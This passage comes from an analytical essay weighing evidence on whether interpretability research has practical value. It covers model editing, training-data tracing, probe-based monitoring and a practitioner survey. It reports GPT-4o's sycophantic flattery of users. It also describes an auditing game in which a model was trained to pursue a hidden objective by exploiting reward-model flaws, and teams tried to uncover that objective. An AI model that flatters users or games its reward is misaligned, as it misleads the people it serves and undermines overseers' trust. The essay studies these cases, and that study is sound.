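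On that definition, interpretability can hardly fail. Any engineer who studies a model's mistakes before changing it is doing interpretability, so every improvement counts in the field's favour. Potts replies that sceptics who exclude the step from analysis to improvement define the field too narrowly. This reply is reasonable for register tokens, where researchers looked inside the network and fixed what they found. But the critics mainly targeted particular tools, such as LIME, SHAP and SAEs, and a general defence of studying models doesn't show that those tools work. Potts accepts that people can still criticise particular techniques.

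*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, gives a longer list of successes with a similar problem. It credits interpretability with latent adversarial training because the method builds on findings about how models represent concepts. Casper, who has worked on the method, had recommended it partly because developers can use it without explaining the network. The paper also lists representation finetuning, a way of adapting a model by adjusting its activations. Potts had suggested to Casper that this might count as useful engineering. Casper found the argument only partly convincing, because interpretability had mostly inspired the method rather than contributed a specific finding about how a model works.

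Defenders also cite model editing, in which researchers change a few of a model's weights to alter a fact it has learned. In the best-known demonstration, they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the edit affected more than a single sentence. In an interview with Wiblin, however, Nanda said that the method had added a new fact so strong that it drowned out the old one, rather than replacing it. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome".

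The difference would matter to a company that wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights because, as Nanda points out, suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge. The editing experiment succeeded at the task its designers tested, but people still misunderstood what it had done.

Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples has a more direct use. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Agia and colleagues that identified which demonstrations were making a robot worse at its task. After discarding the harmful ones, the researchers got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Measuring how much the tracing contributed would require comparing it with simpler ways of choosing a third of the data, such as asking people to pick the best demonstrations. Only 2% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz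 and colleagues surveyed concerned such methods.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the successes they cite represent a small part of the literature, and that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability outperforms the alternatives. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and ordinary training, not only with each other. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that the work was not actionable enough.

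### Safety audits

Potts is much less confident about safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and GPT-4o's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's weights or activations. Potts says that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it could help with safety, but that he still has no success story to point to.

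This concession fits badly with his broad definition. He says informal analysis revealed the causes of the sycophancy, but he had counted informal analysis as interpretability when it led to better models. If he counts it here too, the sycophancy case is a success for the field. Otherwise, he loses some of his examples of better models, though not register tokens or induction heads.

Nanda does claim a success in safety. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. They had taught the model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. According to Wiblin's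 summary of the interview, teams with sparse autoencoders won.

This was close to a fair trial of interpretability tools, because the organisers knew the right answer and the auditors did not. But it didn't separate the effect of the tools from that of other advantages. The three teams that found the objective all had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

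The game therefore shows that auditors with enough access can find a planted objective and that SAEs can help them find it quickly, but not that SAEs add much for someone who can search the training data. Another team with the data but no access to the model's internals would have helped to test that. SAEs might matter more in a real audit, where the training data could be too large to read and might never mention the objective.

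AI companies have also examined models' internals when assessing them for release. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which analysed the model's activations, as a concrete and well-tested use of interpretability. Such an analysis would meet the practical standard only if it changed a decision, for example by leading a company to retrain a model that had passed its behavioural tests.

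Probes may already be useful in day-to-day monitoring. Wiblin reports 99.9% accuracy for the probes that beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas having another language model read everything might cost 100 times as much. Few interpretability tools have such a practical advantage over a real alternative.

Even a probe this accurate can raise many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe is right 99.9% of the time about harmful and harmless requests alike. In a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every real case. A company could still use it to decide which requests a more expensive system should check. But the probe only detects that the activations look as they do for harmful requests, without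 explaining anything, so its success supports research on internals more than explanations.

Nanda's expectations for mechanistic interpretability have changed accordingly, from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He doesn't think any method, including this one, can guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards.

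### What practitioners report

People who use explanation tools at work are fairly positive about them. Of the 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 (44.1%) said explanations had helped significantly with a recent project, and 11 (32.4%) said they had helped moderately. Respondents could name more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust, and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

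Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand. Fifteen respondents reported significant help, and 15 didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The published totals don't show how much these groups overlap, but many respondents had no good way of knowing whether the help was real.

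Their methods of checking add to the doubt. Fifteen respondents used the most common method, comparing the explanation with what experts already believed, which favours explanations that confirm expectations. This would have helped someone reject the horse classifier, because no expert would identify a horse by a source tag. But it could also lead people to accept a plausible explanation of a faulty model, or to dismiss a correct explanation that revealed something new. Only four respondents had run a study with users.

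Even so, reports from 26 people that a tool helped them are some evidence against the view that nobody has a use for it. An inaccurate explanation of a model may still help data scientists, for instance by prompting them to check a suspicious column in their data. The survey can't show whether a simple chart of the data would have worked just as well.

Users' praise for a system can also leave unclear what made it useful. Orgad and colleagues say that radiologists could use a tool by Prenosil and colleagues with confidence because it was transparent. The tool combines GPT-4 with hand-written rules to extract information from clinical records. Its transparency came from building readable rules into the system, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, not from a separate method that explained GPT-4. The experiments on overreliance also found that users' confidence does not prove they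 make better decisions.

In banking, the public evidence so far mostly shows interest in the tools. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents a podcast in which two quantitative analysts from Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank could measure the value of such monitoring by recording which faults it catches and how long ordinary checks of the model's outputs take to catch the same ones.
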